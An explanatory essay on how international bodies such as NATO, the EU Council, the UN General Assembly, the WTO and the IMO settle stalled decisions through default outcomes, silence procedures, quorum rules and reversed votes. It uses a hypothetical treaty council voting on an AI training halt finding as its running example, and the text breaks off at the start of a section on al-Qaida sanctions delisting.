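# Deadlines, silence procedures and quorum rules that settle stalled international decisions

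## What a default outcome is and when a decision counts as stalled

Suppose a treaty council must decide whether a new AI model has crossed a capability threshold. Eight members think it has, four think it has not, and three abstain. Whether the developer may continue training the model now depends on the council's rules for when members cannot agree.

International bodies sometimes fail to agree on sanctions, trade disputes, inspections and budgets. Their rules on how many members must agree before the body can act also determine, explicitly or by implication, what happens if it reaches no decision. This result is called the default outcome. Often nothing changes, but a text may also take effect because nobody objected in time, a mandate may expire, or sanctions that the UN Security Council had lifted may return because the Council did not vote to keep them lifted.

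The council in the example has to decide on a halt finding, an official finding that an AI system has crossed a capability threshold, which obliges states to stop certain training. No treaty in force provides for one. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, described the two UN bodies founded in 2025, a scientific panel and a dialogue on governance, whose job is to assess evidence and build agreement among countries. In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. But these promises come only from companies, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power.

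Agreements that could force AI developers to slow down or stop exist only as proposals. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argued for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted the articles of a treaty but conceded that the political will for it does not yet exist. Evidence on how a divided council would handle a finding that calls for a halt therefore has to come from bodies that decide other matters.

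### The four parts of a decision rule

A decision rule specifies who may start the process, how much time is allowed, how many votes are needed for which action, and what happens if there are not enough votes. Each of these can change the result, though arguments about voting tend to focus on the number of votes.

In the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the 27 member states vote on EU laws, the majority required depends on who makes the proposal. A proposal from the European Commission needs the support of 55% of the states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A proposal that comes from neither the Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief needs 72% of the states (20 of 27) and the same share of the population, according to the Council's explanatory page *Qualified majority*. A text backed by 17 states with at least 65% of the population therefore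 passes if the Commission proposed it but fails if a group of governments did. In the case of a halt finding, if only member states can put a model on the agenda, a model that none of them raises never comes to a vote.

The UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* set a strict deadline for resolving ties. If a vote on anything but an election is tied, members vote again within 48 hours, and a second tie means the proposal is rejected. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may vote when they cannot reach consensus, but for most decisions no rule fixes how long they must try first, as Van den Bossche (2025) pointed out in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*. They have hardly ever voted in 30 years, and a proposal can remain pending indefinitely without anyone having to declare it rejected.

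Requiring nine votes to adopt a finding is very different from requiring nine votes to reject one. The General Assembly uses the second kind of rule for points of order. When a delegate raises one, the president rules on it immediately. If another delegate appeals, the ruling stands unless a majority of those voting overrules it, so a tie leaves the ruling in place.

Drafters can change one of the four parts without changing the others. The South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) said that the WTO's procedural rules could introduce notice periods, the referral of deadlocked matters, or silence procedures, under which a text takes effect unless a member objects before a set time. The rules could not alter the standard of agreement, which is set in the WTO's founding treaty.

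### When the text names no default

Many rules do not state the fourth part, but they still have one. The political economist Elinor Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, argued that any formula for a joint decision must include a "no agreement" condition, because people who have to agree may always fail to. She listed several types: the existing state of affairs continues, everyone gets nothing, chance decides, or an outside rule or decision maker settles the matter. If a treaty does not specify an outcome, the existing state of affairs usually continues.

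Ostrom also recounted a set of laboratory experiments from 1979 that show how much this clause can affect outcomes. David Grether, Mark Isaac and Charles Plott had committees allocate airport landing slots by unanimous vote, and varied only what would happen if a committee failed to agree. Under one default, current holders kept their slots. Under another, the experimenters assigned slots at random, and under a third they took slots from those with the most and gave them to those with few or none. The committees' results depended strongly on which default applied. Laboratory committees differ greatly from treaty councils, but the experiments varied the default while keeping the voting rule constant, which is seldom possible in real institutions.

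The meaning of "nothing changes" depends on whether the group already has a common policy. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf observed in *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988) that theorists of unanimity had usually pictured a group without one, whose members remain free to go their own way if they fail to agree. Once a common policy exists and nobody can leave, failure to agree keeps that policy in force, and under unanimity a single member that still likes it can prevent its repeal.

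His main case was the European Community's farm policy, which guaranteed farmers high prices. It shows that a policy's effects can grow even when its basic scheme stays in place. Spending rose from about 6 billion European currency units in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. Scharpf blamed this only partly on the voting rule. West Germany had a financial interest in restraint, but it had itself wanted high prices and accepted the expense in return for open markets for its industry.

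The same reversal would occur with AI training. Before any finding that training must halt, a default of "nothing changes" lets training continue and models keep improving. After such a finding, the same default keeps the halt in place, and if lifting it requires unanimity, a single state can block that.

### Consensus, unanimity and qualified majority

Consensus means adoption without a vote when no member formally objects. A government that dislikes a text may still let it through by staying silent. The WTO's definition counts only members present at the meeting, so an absent delegation cannot object. NATO says it decides by common consent, without voting, and that members consult until a decision is acceptable to all.

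Strict unanimity requires everyone to agree, not just that nobody objects. Ostrom compared it to a bank's safe-deposit box that opens only with two keys held by two people. The EU uses a looser form, in which no state may vote against a decision. The Council of the European Union's *Unanimity* explains that abstentions do not prevent a decision.

A qualified majority is a threshold higher or more complex than half the votes. The General Assembly needs two thirds of those voting for what its rules call important questions, including recommendations on peace and security, the admission of new members and the budget. The EU's double test of states and population is more elaborate and includes a safeguard against the largest countries. Blocking a Commission proposal takes at least four states, so three cannot do it, however many people they represent.

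### Abstention, absence, objection and veto

A member that abstains is present but votes neither yes nor no. The effect on a proposal depends on what the body counts. The UN General Assembly does not count abstentions, so if 97 of its 193 members attend and 60 abstain, an ordinary proposal can pass by 19 votes to 18. In the EU, an abstention has the effect of a vote against when a proposal needs a qualified majority, but does not block one that needs unanimity. A Security Council proposal needs nine votes in favour out of 15, so an abstention, like a "no", does not help it reach nine.

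Absence can have the opposite effect to abstention. Under EU unanimity, according to EU Monitor's *Council decides by unanimity*, the vote cannot take place if one state is missing, though that state could have attended and abstained without blocking the decision. Under WTO consensus, a member's absence removes a possible objection.

A delegation can also attend but take no part in the vote. Algeria did this on 31 October 2024, when the Security Council renewed its mission in Western Sahara by 12 votes to none with two abstentions. Sievers and Daws (2024) noted in *Algeria's non-participation in 2024 Western Sahara vote is first such case* that when a permanent member does this, it has the effect of an abstention.

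An objection is a formal statement that a member does not accept a proposal. One objection is enough to stop a proposal under consensus, but under majority voting it has no force beyond the objector's own vote.

Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can defeat a proposal by voting against it, except on procedural matters. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Draft resolution on Palestine receives only eight affirmative votes*, called such a vote a veto only if the proposal had the nine votes it needed and would otherwise have passed. On 30 December 2014, the United States voted against a Jordanian draft on ending the Israeli occupation, but the draft had only eight votes in favour, so the American vote was not a veto.

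A permanent member that abstains does not veto a resolution, although the UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members and some early legal scholars took that to mean all five had to vote yes. In April 1946 the Soviet Union abstained on a resolution about Spain, remarking that a vote against would have made its adoption impossible, and the resolution passed. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) traces the later cases, including a December 1973 resolution that passed with ten votes, none from a permanent member. The International Court of Justice endorsed the practice in 1971. When the Soviet Union stayed away from the Council in 1950, a dispute arose over whether absence should count in the same way as abstention.

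### Three kinds of deadlock

A decision counts as stalled, or in deadlock, when a body has not made it by the time it is due. If no rule sets a date, the decision is in practice due at the meeting where it is on the agenda. A decision can stall because the body held no vote, the vote failed, or too few members were present.

Decisions at the WTO can deadlock without a vote. In April 2025 Colombia, speaking for 130 members, asked for the 86th time that the organisation begin appointing members of its Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. The United States objected, as it had every time before, and blocked the request that day. A member can also block a decision earlier by rejecting the meeting's agenda. Van den Bossche, a former chair of the Appellate Body, described how the United States did this before a meeting at which Venezuela was due to get a panel to examine American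 trade restrictions. The meeting could not take place without an agreed agenda.

In 2014 a Jordanian draft resolution failed in the UN Security Council with eight votes in favour, two against and five abstentions, one short of the nine it needed. When a vote fails this way, the body has refused to adopt the text but has not committed itself to the opposite view. For example, if a council needed nine votes to declare a model dangerous and got only eight, it would not have found the model safe.

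A failed vote need not end the matter. Sievers and Daws observed that the Security Council's rules do not prevent a sponsor from bringing back the identical text. The General Assembly, by contrast, needs a two-thirds majority to reopen a rejected proposal in the same session.

The last cause of deadlock is the lack of a quorum, the number of members who must be present or take part for a decision to be valid. In the UN General Assembly, a third of the 193 members (65) must be present to open a debate, and a majority (97) must be present to take a decision. A meeting of 65 to 96 members can therefore debate a proposal but not adopt it.

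A default clause has to cover every way a decision can stall. If a treaty provides that a question passes to a second body "when a proposal fails to obtain nine votes", a state that expects to lose in the second body has a reason to keep the proposal off the agenda, because the question can't pass to that body until a vote has been held.

### A council of 15

All 15 members of the council from the opening example are present, none has a veto, and they are deciding whether to adopt a halt finding. Eight vote for, four vote against, and three abstain. Where a single objection is enough to block the finding, the four opponents object and it is not adopted.

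| Rule | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nine votes needed to adopt the finding | 8 for | No finding; training continues |
| Finding stands unless nine vote to reject it | 4 against | Finding stands; training stops |
| One objection blocks the finding | 4 objections | No finding; training continues |

The first and third rules give the same result here, but that result is easier to change under the first. When the council needs nine votes to adopt the finding, one abstaining member switching to support is enough to stop the training. When a single objection blocks the finding, even a fourteen-to-one vote fails, so supporters have to persuade all four opponents not to object. The finding is most secure when nine votes are needed to reject it, because the four opponents would have to win over all three abstainers and two of the supporters.

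If adoption requires nine votes, the three abstentions have the same effect as three votes against, even if the abstainers believe they are staying out of the dispute. Under the other two rules, the abstentions do not count against the finding.

How the body treats abstentions can also decide the outcome by itself. The General Assembly ignores them, so eight votes out of 12 make exactly two thirds, which is enough even for an important question. Under the EU's qualified majority, the same eight votes are 53% of the members, and the finding fails by one state.

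## Silence procedures and written procedures

A silence procedure lets members decide by consensus without a meeting. The chair sends every member a text and a deadline. Silence counts as agreement, so a member that wants to stop the text has to object in writing by the deadline.

Silence has different effects in two related procedures. In an ordinary written procedure, members vote by written reply instead of at a meeting, and a missing reply does not count as a yes vote. Under tacit acceptance, a treaty amendment binds every party that does not object within a set period, so a government can take on a new legal duty without doing anything.

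### How NATO allies agree by silence

NATO's founding treaty requires unanimous agreement to invite a new member, but it sets no voting procedure for the thousands of other decisions the alliance takes each year. Leo Michel (2024), a defence analyst, described the practice that has developed instead. A proposal can come from the Secretary General, the international staff or any ally, and the staff play the largest part. Before anyone circulates a text for decision, diplomats discuss it in committees, among the national missions at headquarters and in the allies' capitals, looking for objections and trying out compromises. Most of the deciding happens at this stage, before the matter reaches the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest political body.

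Ambassadors to NATO cannot always give their governments' final position at a meeting. In that case, the Secretary General or a committee chair may send out the text with a deadline. An ally that objects must notify the staff in writing before the deadline. Diplomats call this breaking silence. If no ally does so, NATO treats the text as approved. If one does, the text normally goes back to the relevant committee for more work.

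By tradition, NATO does not publish the names of allies that break silence, though governments sometimes leak the names when publicity suits them. Because allies do not vote, they cannot formally abstain. An ally with doubts can only block the text or let it through, and if it does not block, its silence looks the same as that of the government that proposed the text.

The Secretary General may lobby an ally that objects but cannot overrule it. Michel wrote in *NATO Decisionmaking* (August 2003) that an official who tries to override one ally's objection is likely to provoke more objections from allies who fear for their own right to object later.

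### Greece and the Kosovo air campaign

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over its conduct in Kosovo without Security Council authorisation. Polls showed that about 95% of the Greek public opposed the intervention, but the Greek government did not break silence on the decisions to use force. It could still keep its own forces out of the combat missions, because allies that agree to a NATO operation are not firmly obliged to join it, and it did so.

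Michel argued that a show of hands might have ended differently because the Greek government might have given in to pressure at home to vote against. A Greek "no" could then have made it easier for one or two other reluctant allies to follow. Voters can hold a government responsible for a public vote in favour, but a government that stays silent can tell them it merely stood aside, while also avoiding a quarrel with its allies.

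Paul Gallis described the same attraction in *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (2003), a study for the US Congress based mainly on interviews with American, European and NATO officials. Under the silence procedure, a government that dislikes a measure can avoid confronting the others face to face, and it is partly shielded from press reports that it is out of step.

Nobody can test Michel's judgement about what a vote would have done. Besides not having to vote yes, Greece did not have to fight. If the campaign had depended on Greek aircraft, the chance to stay silent might not have been enough.

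The allies also reduced how often they needed everyone's consent. They authorised Secretary General Javier Solana to start, suspend or end the first phase of the air strikes. According to Gallis, the Council had to approve only moves from one phase of the campaign to the next, for example from air defences and airfields to bridges and fuel depots. Press reports at the time claimed that every government had to approve each target. When the Council had to decide, it usually took 48 hours or less.

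Dial (2022) pointed out in *To Protect the Pledge* that silence also helps powerful countries make side deals, because governments can plausibly deny that they traded money or favours for a decision. Outsiders then cannot tell whether an ally dropped its objection because the text improved or because of a side deal.

### Turkey's request in February 2003

Four years later the procedure failed publicly. The United States was preparing to invade Iraq, and Turkey, which borders Iraq, feared an attack. In late January 2003 the American ambassador suggested that NATO's military authorities start planning Turkey's defence. Belgium, France, Germany and, at first, Luxembourg withheld their agreement because they considered such planning premature and thought it would signal that NATO accepted the "logic of war" while the Security Council was still debating Iraq.

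On 10 February Turkey formally asked for consultations. When it requested the defence plans, Belgium, France and Germany objected. Secretary General George Robertson circulated a formal decision sheet, the three governments broke silence, and leaks soon revealed who they were. Michel and Gallis differ on the order of events. Gallis writes that the three governments sent letters in response to an American request, before Turkey asked for consultations.

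The allies ended the deadlock by moving Turkey's request for help from the North Atlantic Council to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat because it had left NATO's integrated military structure in 1966. Germany, which was willing to help Turkey, dropped its opposition, and Belgium, now isolated, did the same. The committee ordered plans for the assistance on 16 February 2003 and authorised it on 19 February, including radar aircraft and missile defences.

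Gallis thought the silence procedure was more likely to succeed when only one government would have to send the letter, because that government might hold back for fear of isolation. In 2003 three governments objected together. Moving the decision to the committee worked because it excluded France and left Belgium isolated, but the committee also decided by consensus, so Belgium could still have blocked the plans there. Gallis also noted that this manoeuvre could exclude only France. NATO dissolved the committee in 2010, a year after France rejoined the military structure.

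### Spain and the 2025 spending pledge

In June 2025 Secretary General Mark Rutte sent the 32 allied capitals a draft declaration for the coming summit in The Hague that would commit every ally to spending 5% of its gross domestic product (GDP) on defence and related security by 2035. The text would have become final if no country had objected, LaPresse (2025) reported, citing the Spanish newspaper *El País*. On 19 June Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, broke the silence with a letter to Rutte in which he called the target unreasonable and counterproductive. NATO does not customarily name objectors, but Sánchez's opposition was public at once. Ambassadors met the next day and failed to reach a deal, according to a news agency report carried by SpaceWar.

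They reached agreement on Sunday 22 June. According to Babel's *All NATO members have agreed to a statement of the goal*, this became possible when diplomats replaced "we commit" with "the allies commit", which allowed Sánchez to argue that the pledge did not cover Spain. The same day, Rutte (2025) wrote to him that Spain would have the flexibility to choose its own path to the military capabilities NATO had asked of it, and that a review would follow in 2029. Sánchez accepted the new draft in a written reply, which the Government of Spain (2025) forwarded to NATO. In it, he stated his understanding that Spain had committed to delivering those capabilities, whatever share of GDP that took.

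NATO's leaders issued *The Hague Summit Declaration* (2025) on 25 June, but governments disagreed about what it required. Spain had already announced that it would spend 2.1% of GDP, less than half the headline figure (La Moncloa, *Pedro Sánchez's speech following the agreement reached between Spain and NATO*, 2025). AFP reported that NATO diplomats denied that Spain had an exception (*Spain publishes NATO letter to back spending exemption claim*, 2025). Euronews (2025) found that Slovakia also seemed to interpret the pledge in its own way.

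Spain's objection therefore held up the declaration for only three days. The other allies resolved it by accepting a sentence that governments could interpret differently. They had good reason to do so, with a summit two days away and President Trump expecting a 5% pledge.

The consensus rule has also left NATO without a text. On 3 December 2026, Jutarnji list's *Propala šansa da NATO postigne prijelomni dogovor* (2026), citing Politico, reported that the allies were so divided that even an attempt at a joint statement had failed.

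### Written votes and silence in the EU Council

EU member states have limited silence procedures in ways that NATO's customs do not. Article 12 of the rules in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 adopting the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2009), as amended up to January 2024, distinguishes an ordinary written vote from a simplified one.

The Council can decide unanimously to use the ordinary written vote for urgent matters. Under wording that dates from July 2022, Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors, can also decide to use it, by the majority required for the measure itself. In special circumstances the Council's president may propose a written vote, but every member must agree. The European Commission must also agree if it brought the matter to the Council.

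The decision whether to hold a written vote can itself cause a deadlock. When a measure needs unanimity, a single government can refuse the written vote and delay the decision until a meeting, without revealing what it thinks of the measure. When a qualified majority is enough, Coreper can choose a written vote even if that government objects. Members then vote by reply, and Article 12 has no clause that counts a missing reply as a yes.

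The simplified form does contain one. The rules call it the silence procedure, and the Council presidency can start it without a prior vote. The text counts as adopted at the end of the period the presidency has set, unless a member objects. It covers only four matters:

- replies to questions from members of the European Parliament, once Coreper has examined the draft;
- appointments to the Economic and Social Committee and the Committee of the Regions, which are advisory bodies, again after Coreper has examined the draft;
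- decisions to consult other EU institutions or bodies where the treaties require it;
- measures to carry out the common foreign and security policy, sent through COREU, the EU's diplomatic message network.

For the first three, the period is normally three working days. The Council of the European Union's *Simplified written procedure* (2026), a notice from Thursday 23 July 2026, shows how this works. Coreper had examined a set of draft replies to parliamentary questions the day before. Governments could object by email until 16:00 on Monday 27 July, and if none did, the replies would count as adopted.

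The list contains no laws and is mostly routine business. The exception is foreign policy, where member states generally need unanimity anyway, so a lone objector could also block a decision at a meeting. Appointments to the advisory bodies normally require a qualified majority. An objector can stop an appointment from passing by silence, but ministers can still outvote that state when they meet.

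### The General Assembly without meetings

In the spring of 2020, the pandemic stopped the UN General Assembly's meetings in New York, and members could no longer ask for a vote on a resolution, as any member normally can. Decision 74/544 of 27 March 2020 allowed the Assembly's president, Tijjani Muhammad-Bande, to circulate drafts under a silence procedure of at least 72 hours. The decision was to lapse at the end of May unless members extended it by the same procedure, according to the summary of the UN General Assembly's *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly*.

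The UN General Assembly's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020) described how the silence procedure would work. The president first consulted the General Committee, which steers the Assembly's business, and then sent all members the draft and the exact deadline for objections. Members had to object by letter or diplomatic note. If none did, the president confirmed the adoption in a second letter, and members could submit written explanations of their position. If a member objected, the president announced that silence had been broken. He could then ask the sponsors or a facilitator to consult further and could put a revised draft through another round. According to the document, no vote was technically possible.

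The silence procedure worked well for routine business. The UN General Assembly's *Taking note of the resolutions and decisions adopted* (2020) lists 37 resolutions that passed by silence between March and August. Of these, 21 date from 30 June, and nearly all of those concern peacekeeping finances. Members also extended the procedure three times.

Disputed texts fared worse. On 2 April the Assembly considered two rival drafts on COVID-19. One, from Ghana, Indonesia, Liechtenstein, Norway, Singapore and Switzerland, met no objection and became resolution 74/270. The other, from Russia and four co-sponsors, also called for an end to trade wars and to sanctions the Security Council had not approved. Diplomats told reporters that the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Ukraine had objected to it, according to The Day's *UN adopts resolution urging global cooperation on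 COVID-19*.

Muhammad-Bande (2020) first extended the deadline for the Russian draft to 7 April. Later the same day he ended the procedure, because several delegations had made clear that more time would not settle their differences. A revised draft went out on 17 April and failed on 22 April. The National reported that Iran and Syria blocked a Saudi resolution on the pandemic that same day. Under the Assembly's usual rules, Russia could have demanded a vote. It might well have lost, but the result would have shown how many governments were on each side.

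Objections could also reshape a text that almost every state supported. A declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary was due to pass by silence on 24 June 2020. The United Kingdom, on behalf of itself, Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand and the United States, objected to the phrase "shared vision for a common future". *Statement in response to the UK's position on a resolution*, by UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, explained that the phrase resembled language the Chinese Communist Party uses about its foreign policy. UNA-UK counted six states against the other 187.

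The Hindu's *UN declaration delayed over climate text* reported that Muhammad-Bande substituted "the common future of present and coming generations". Nobody objected to the new wording before the deadline, but one state raised a concern about a sentence on greenhouse gases. On 3 July Muhammad-Bande proposed another change and started a new silence period, which ended without objection on 7 July. The six states had obtained one change and a single state another, in a text that would have passed easily by majority vote. However, the anniversary declaration was meant to show that all members agreed, which a vote of 187 to 6 would not have done.

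In June Muhammad-Bande had also proposed a way to vote without a meeting. He had to put this proposal under silence too, and it failed on 19 June because silence was broken, according to the UN General Assembly's *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly, excluding elections* (2020). Members adopted a similar reform, decision 75/510, only once they could meet and vote. It passed on 13 November 2020 by 123 votes to 19, with 29 abstentions, though any one of those 19 could have stopped it under silence.

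The new procedure allows electronic voting when a lasting danger makes meetings impossible. According to the United Nations' *For Exceptional Circumstances, General Assembly Adopts Special Decision-Making Procedure*, the main safeguards are that a majority of members must take part and that they can see one another's votes five minutes before voting closes. Cuba proposed an amendment limiting the procedure to essential business such as budgets and mandate renewals, but the Assembly rejected it by 86 votes to 33, with 42 abstentions.

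### Treaty amendments that bind unless states object

Treaty amendments can also stall because governments that support a change at a conference may then take years to complete the formalities at home. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, had this problem with its 1960 safety convention, known as SOLAS. An amendment could enter into force only after two thirds of the parties had accepted it, so the number of acceptances needed rose as more states joined. None of the amendments that the IMO adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances.

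The 1974 version of SOLAS made acceptance the default for amendments to most of its technical rules. Once the parties adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority, it counts as accepted after two years, or after a different period of at least one year if the parties choose one. It fails only if more than a third of the parties object in that time, or if the objecting parties together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. MARPOL, the IMO's convention on pollution from ships, uses similar thresholds (a third of the parties, or half the tonnage) and a minimum period of ten months.

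In a treaty with 100 parties, 34 objections would block an amendment. Far fewer could be enough under the tonnage test, because a small group of states, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, registers a large share of the world's ships. If the objections meet neither threshold, the amendment enters into force but does not bind the objectors. Blocking a proposal is therefore harder under tacit acceptance than under a silence procedure, where one objection is enough, but easier than under a reversed vote, where a majority or even everyone must reject it.

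The IMO's net-zero framework shows that opponents can stop an amendment before this process begins. The framework would amend MARPOL to limit the greenhouse gas emissions of ships' fuels and charge large ships that exceed the limits. In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. About 80% of the votes cast were in favour, above the two thirds needed for adoption. The United States opposed the framework and, before the October session scheduled to adopt it, threatened supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees.

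On 17 October 2025 Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. An adjournment needs only a simple majority, so the opponents did not have to defeat the framework or gather objections from a third of the parties. Because the committee adopted nothing, the period for objections never started. Tacit acceptance removes only the delay that follows adoption, so it cannot stop a majority from postponing adoption.

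Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a state that rejects an amendment in time is exempt from it, but the amendment still binds the states that did not reject it, however few they are. In June 2024 the World Health Assembly adopted amendments by consensus, including one that created a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency". States had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments or enter reservations.

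The United States rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, arguing that they threatened its sovereignty. The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025 for the states that had not rejected them. Under a NATO-style silence procedure, the American objection would have blocked them for everyone. The regulations avoid that deadlock by letting different rules apply to different countries. That may be tolerable for reporting duties, but it is a serious weakness where a rule works only if every major state follows it.

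### One objector, missed deadlines and unknown support

When a body must make a single common decision, one objector can still block it. In late 2001, one ally other than the United States blocked a proposal for NATO's military authorities to prepare options for supporting humanitarian relief in Afghanistan. Three former American and British officials, Eric Edelman, David Manning and Franklin Miller, described a graver hypothetical case in *NATO's decision process has an Achilles' heel*, published by the Atlantic Council before the alliance's 2024 summit. In it, Russian forces without insignia seize a city in an allied country, and one allied government close to Moscow refuses to invoke the mutual defence clause. The other allies could still fight, but without NATO's command arrangements. The officials wanted the alliance to introduce majority voting for such emergencies.

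Michel considered the consensus rule more helpful than harmful. Under it, NATO invoked its mutual defence clause within 24 hours of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and agreed on new regional defence plans in 2023. These successes show how quickly the allies can act when none of them objects, but they do not address the scenario in which one does. The stronger defence of the rule is that governments will not give it up. After the dispute over Turkey, some American senators wanted to abolish it. Secretary of State Colin Powell replied that no member, including the United States, would let NATO decide on defence commitments without its agreement. In any case, the allies could change the rule only by consensus.

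India's representative told the General Assembly in November 2020 that breaking silence is not a veto. This is true where an objection only sends a text back for more talks or on to a vote. But in the spring of 2020 the Assembly could not vote, so a government that kept objecting could block a text as if it had a veto.

Short deadlines are a particular risk for small missions. A diplomat who covers several committees may have to read a draft, get instructions from home and send a letter within 72 hours, sometimes over a weekend. If the instructions arrive too late for the mission to object, its silence counts as consent. Opponents of electronic voting told the Assembly that it would put developing countries, with their technical and logistical difficulties, at a further disadvantage. The same difficulties can make a delegation miss a silence deadline and lose its power to stop the text, which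 is a greater loss than the one vote out of 193 it would lose by missing an electronic vote. The Assembly's 2020 procedure let members explain their position for two weeks after a text had passed, but an explanation did not undo the adoption.

In a statement on the procedures of the UN Economic and Social Council, quoted in Social Watch's *UN Monitor* (2020), the Philippines supported using the silence procedure only for procedural issues and matters on which there was clear consensus. It said that anything requiring negotiation should wait until delegations could meet.

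A decision made by silence leaves no record of how many governments wanted it. Resolution 74/270 passed without objection, but that alone does not show whether most members supported it or simply did not care to stop it. If a decision later turns out badly, a government that never voted for it can more easily claim that it never really agreed.

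## Findings that stand unless members vote them down

In a reversed vote, an expert or executive body makes a finding or proposal that takes effect unless enough members vote to reject it within a fixed time. A single objection, which would stop a text under a silence procedure, cannot block the finding or proposal, and it stands if members cannot agree.

### Trade rulings before and after 1995

When one WTO member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel, usually of three experts, hears the case and writes a report. The report binds the two sides only once the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all members sit, adopts it. Under the WTO's dispute settlement rules, the body must adopt the report within 60 days of circulation unless one side appeals or members decide by consensus not to adopt it. A single objection prevents that consensus, so the government that won the case can secure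 adoption on its own.

Before 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), governments needed consensus to adopt a dispute panel's report, so the losing government could block a ruling against itself. Losers often let reports pass because they expected to bring complaints of their own, but they could also stall. In November 1976 a panel found that a tax scheme for American exporters amounted to an export subsidy, but governments did not adopt its report until December 1981. Because the loser had to consent, panellists also had a reason to write reports it could accept.

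GATT panels ruled against the European Community's restrictions on banana imports in 1993 and 1994, but the Community and its allies blocked adoption of both reports. Five governments then complained under the WTO, and members adopted the ruling against the Community on 25 September 1997.

The Community still took years to comply. In April 1999 members authorised the United States, also by reversed vote, to retaliate against European exports worth 191.4 million dollars a year. In the 47 years of GATT, governments had authorised retaliation only once, for the Netherlands against the United States in 1952. A final settlement with the Latin American producers came only in 2012. Such a long delay may have been unusual, since *WTO Dispute Settlement Mechanism* (2024), an overview by the WTO Chairs Programme, describes the rate of compliance with rulings as high.

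WTO panels have issued more than 200 reports, and members have never agreed to reject one. The exact total depends on how they are counted. According to the notes to the database *WTO Panel Reports*, some reports only record that the two sides settled, and the panel on American steel tariffs in 2003 put eight reports into one document.

A single government can still delay a case at the start. Raja (2017) reported in *DSB adopts panel ruling in China-EU poultry meat dispute* that on 19 April 2017 members adopted a report that neither China nor the European Union had appealed. At the same meeting, the United States blocked India's request for a panel to examine whether India's own revised rules on imports of poultry and other farm products complied with an earlier ruling. Such an objection works only once, because a government that asks again at the next meeting gets its panel unless everyone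 present opposes it.

The exception for appeals has proved far more damaging. Members cannot consider a report for adoption until any appeal has ended, and no appeal can end now that the Appellate Body has no members. A losing government can therefore block a ruling by appealing it, even though the threshold for rejecting a report has not changed.

### Budget fines and the pressure on the Commission

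After the euro debt crisis, EU governments wanted fines for excessive deficits to be harder for ministers to stop. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), once the Council finds that a euro country has not taken effective action to reduce its deficit, the European Commission has 20 days to recommend a fine of 0.2% of the country's GDP. The fine counts as adopted unless the Council rejects the recommendation by a qualified majority within ten days. The Council also needs a qualified majority to change the amount.

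Only euro countries other than the accused vote. Rejection requires 72% of those countries, with 65% of their combined population. In 2016, when the euro had 19 members, 13 of the other 18 would have had to vote against a fine on Spain to stop it. Germany and France together had about half the population of those 18 countries, so they could have upheld the fine even if the other 16 had voted against it.

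The rule had its main test in 2016. Spain's deficit in 2015 had been 5.1% of GDP and Portugal's 4.4%, both above the EU limit of 3% and the targets the Council had set. On 12 July the Council found that neither country had taken effective action. Spain faced a fine of roughly €2 billion.

On 27 July the Commission recommended fines of zero. The regulation lets a country send the Commission a reasoned request to reduce or cancel a fine, and both countries had done so. The Commission cited the reforms they had already made and their difficult economic circumstances. According to press reports at the time, Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, usually an advocate of strict budget rules, had lobbied commissioners against a fine. The Council accepted the recommendation in August.

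The reversed vote protected a lenient proposal, because a government that wanted Spain to pay would have needed a qualified majority to put the fine back. The drafters of the regulation had assumed that the Commission would propose fines and that ministers would try to stop them. But once ministers could no longer easily reject a recommendation, it made sense to lobby the Commission before it made one.

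The effect of the lobbying is hard to judge because the Commission had its own reasons to avoid a fine, including the fear of feeding hostility to the EU a month after Britain had voted to leave. A fine would also have increased the deficit it was meant to punish. Either way, the Commission made the decision, and the ten-day period did not affect the outcome.

The Commission has been equally reluctant to pursue fines for other economic imbalances, such as large trade deficits or housing bubbles. These fines also stand unless a qualified majority rejects them within ten days, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2010)525*. In the first ten years, the Commission repeatedly found excessive imbalances but never opened the procedure that could lead to a fine.

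Spain did have to pay a fine of €18.93 million under the 2011 regulation for a different offence. The Council imposed it in 2015 because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending. That fine needed an ordinary vote in favour.

### Taking a name off the al-Qaida sanctions list

The Security Council keeps a list of people and organisations linked to al-Qaida and Islamic State, and all states must freeze the assets of those listed. A committee of the Council's 15 members manages the list by consensus. At first, all 15 had to agree to remove a name, so a single government could keep it on the list indefinitely.

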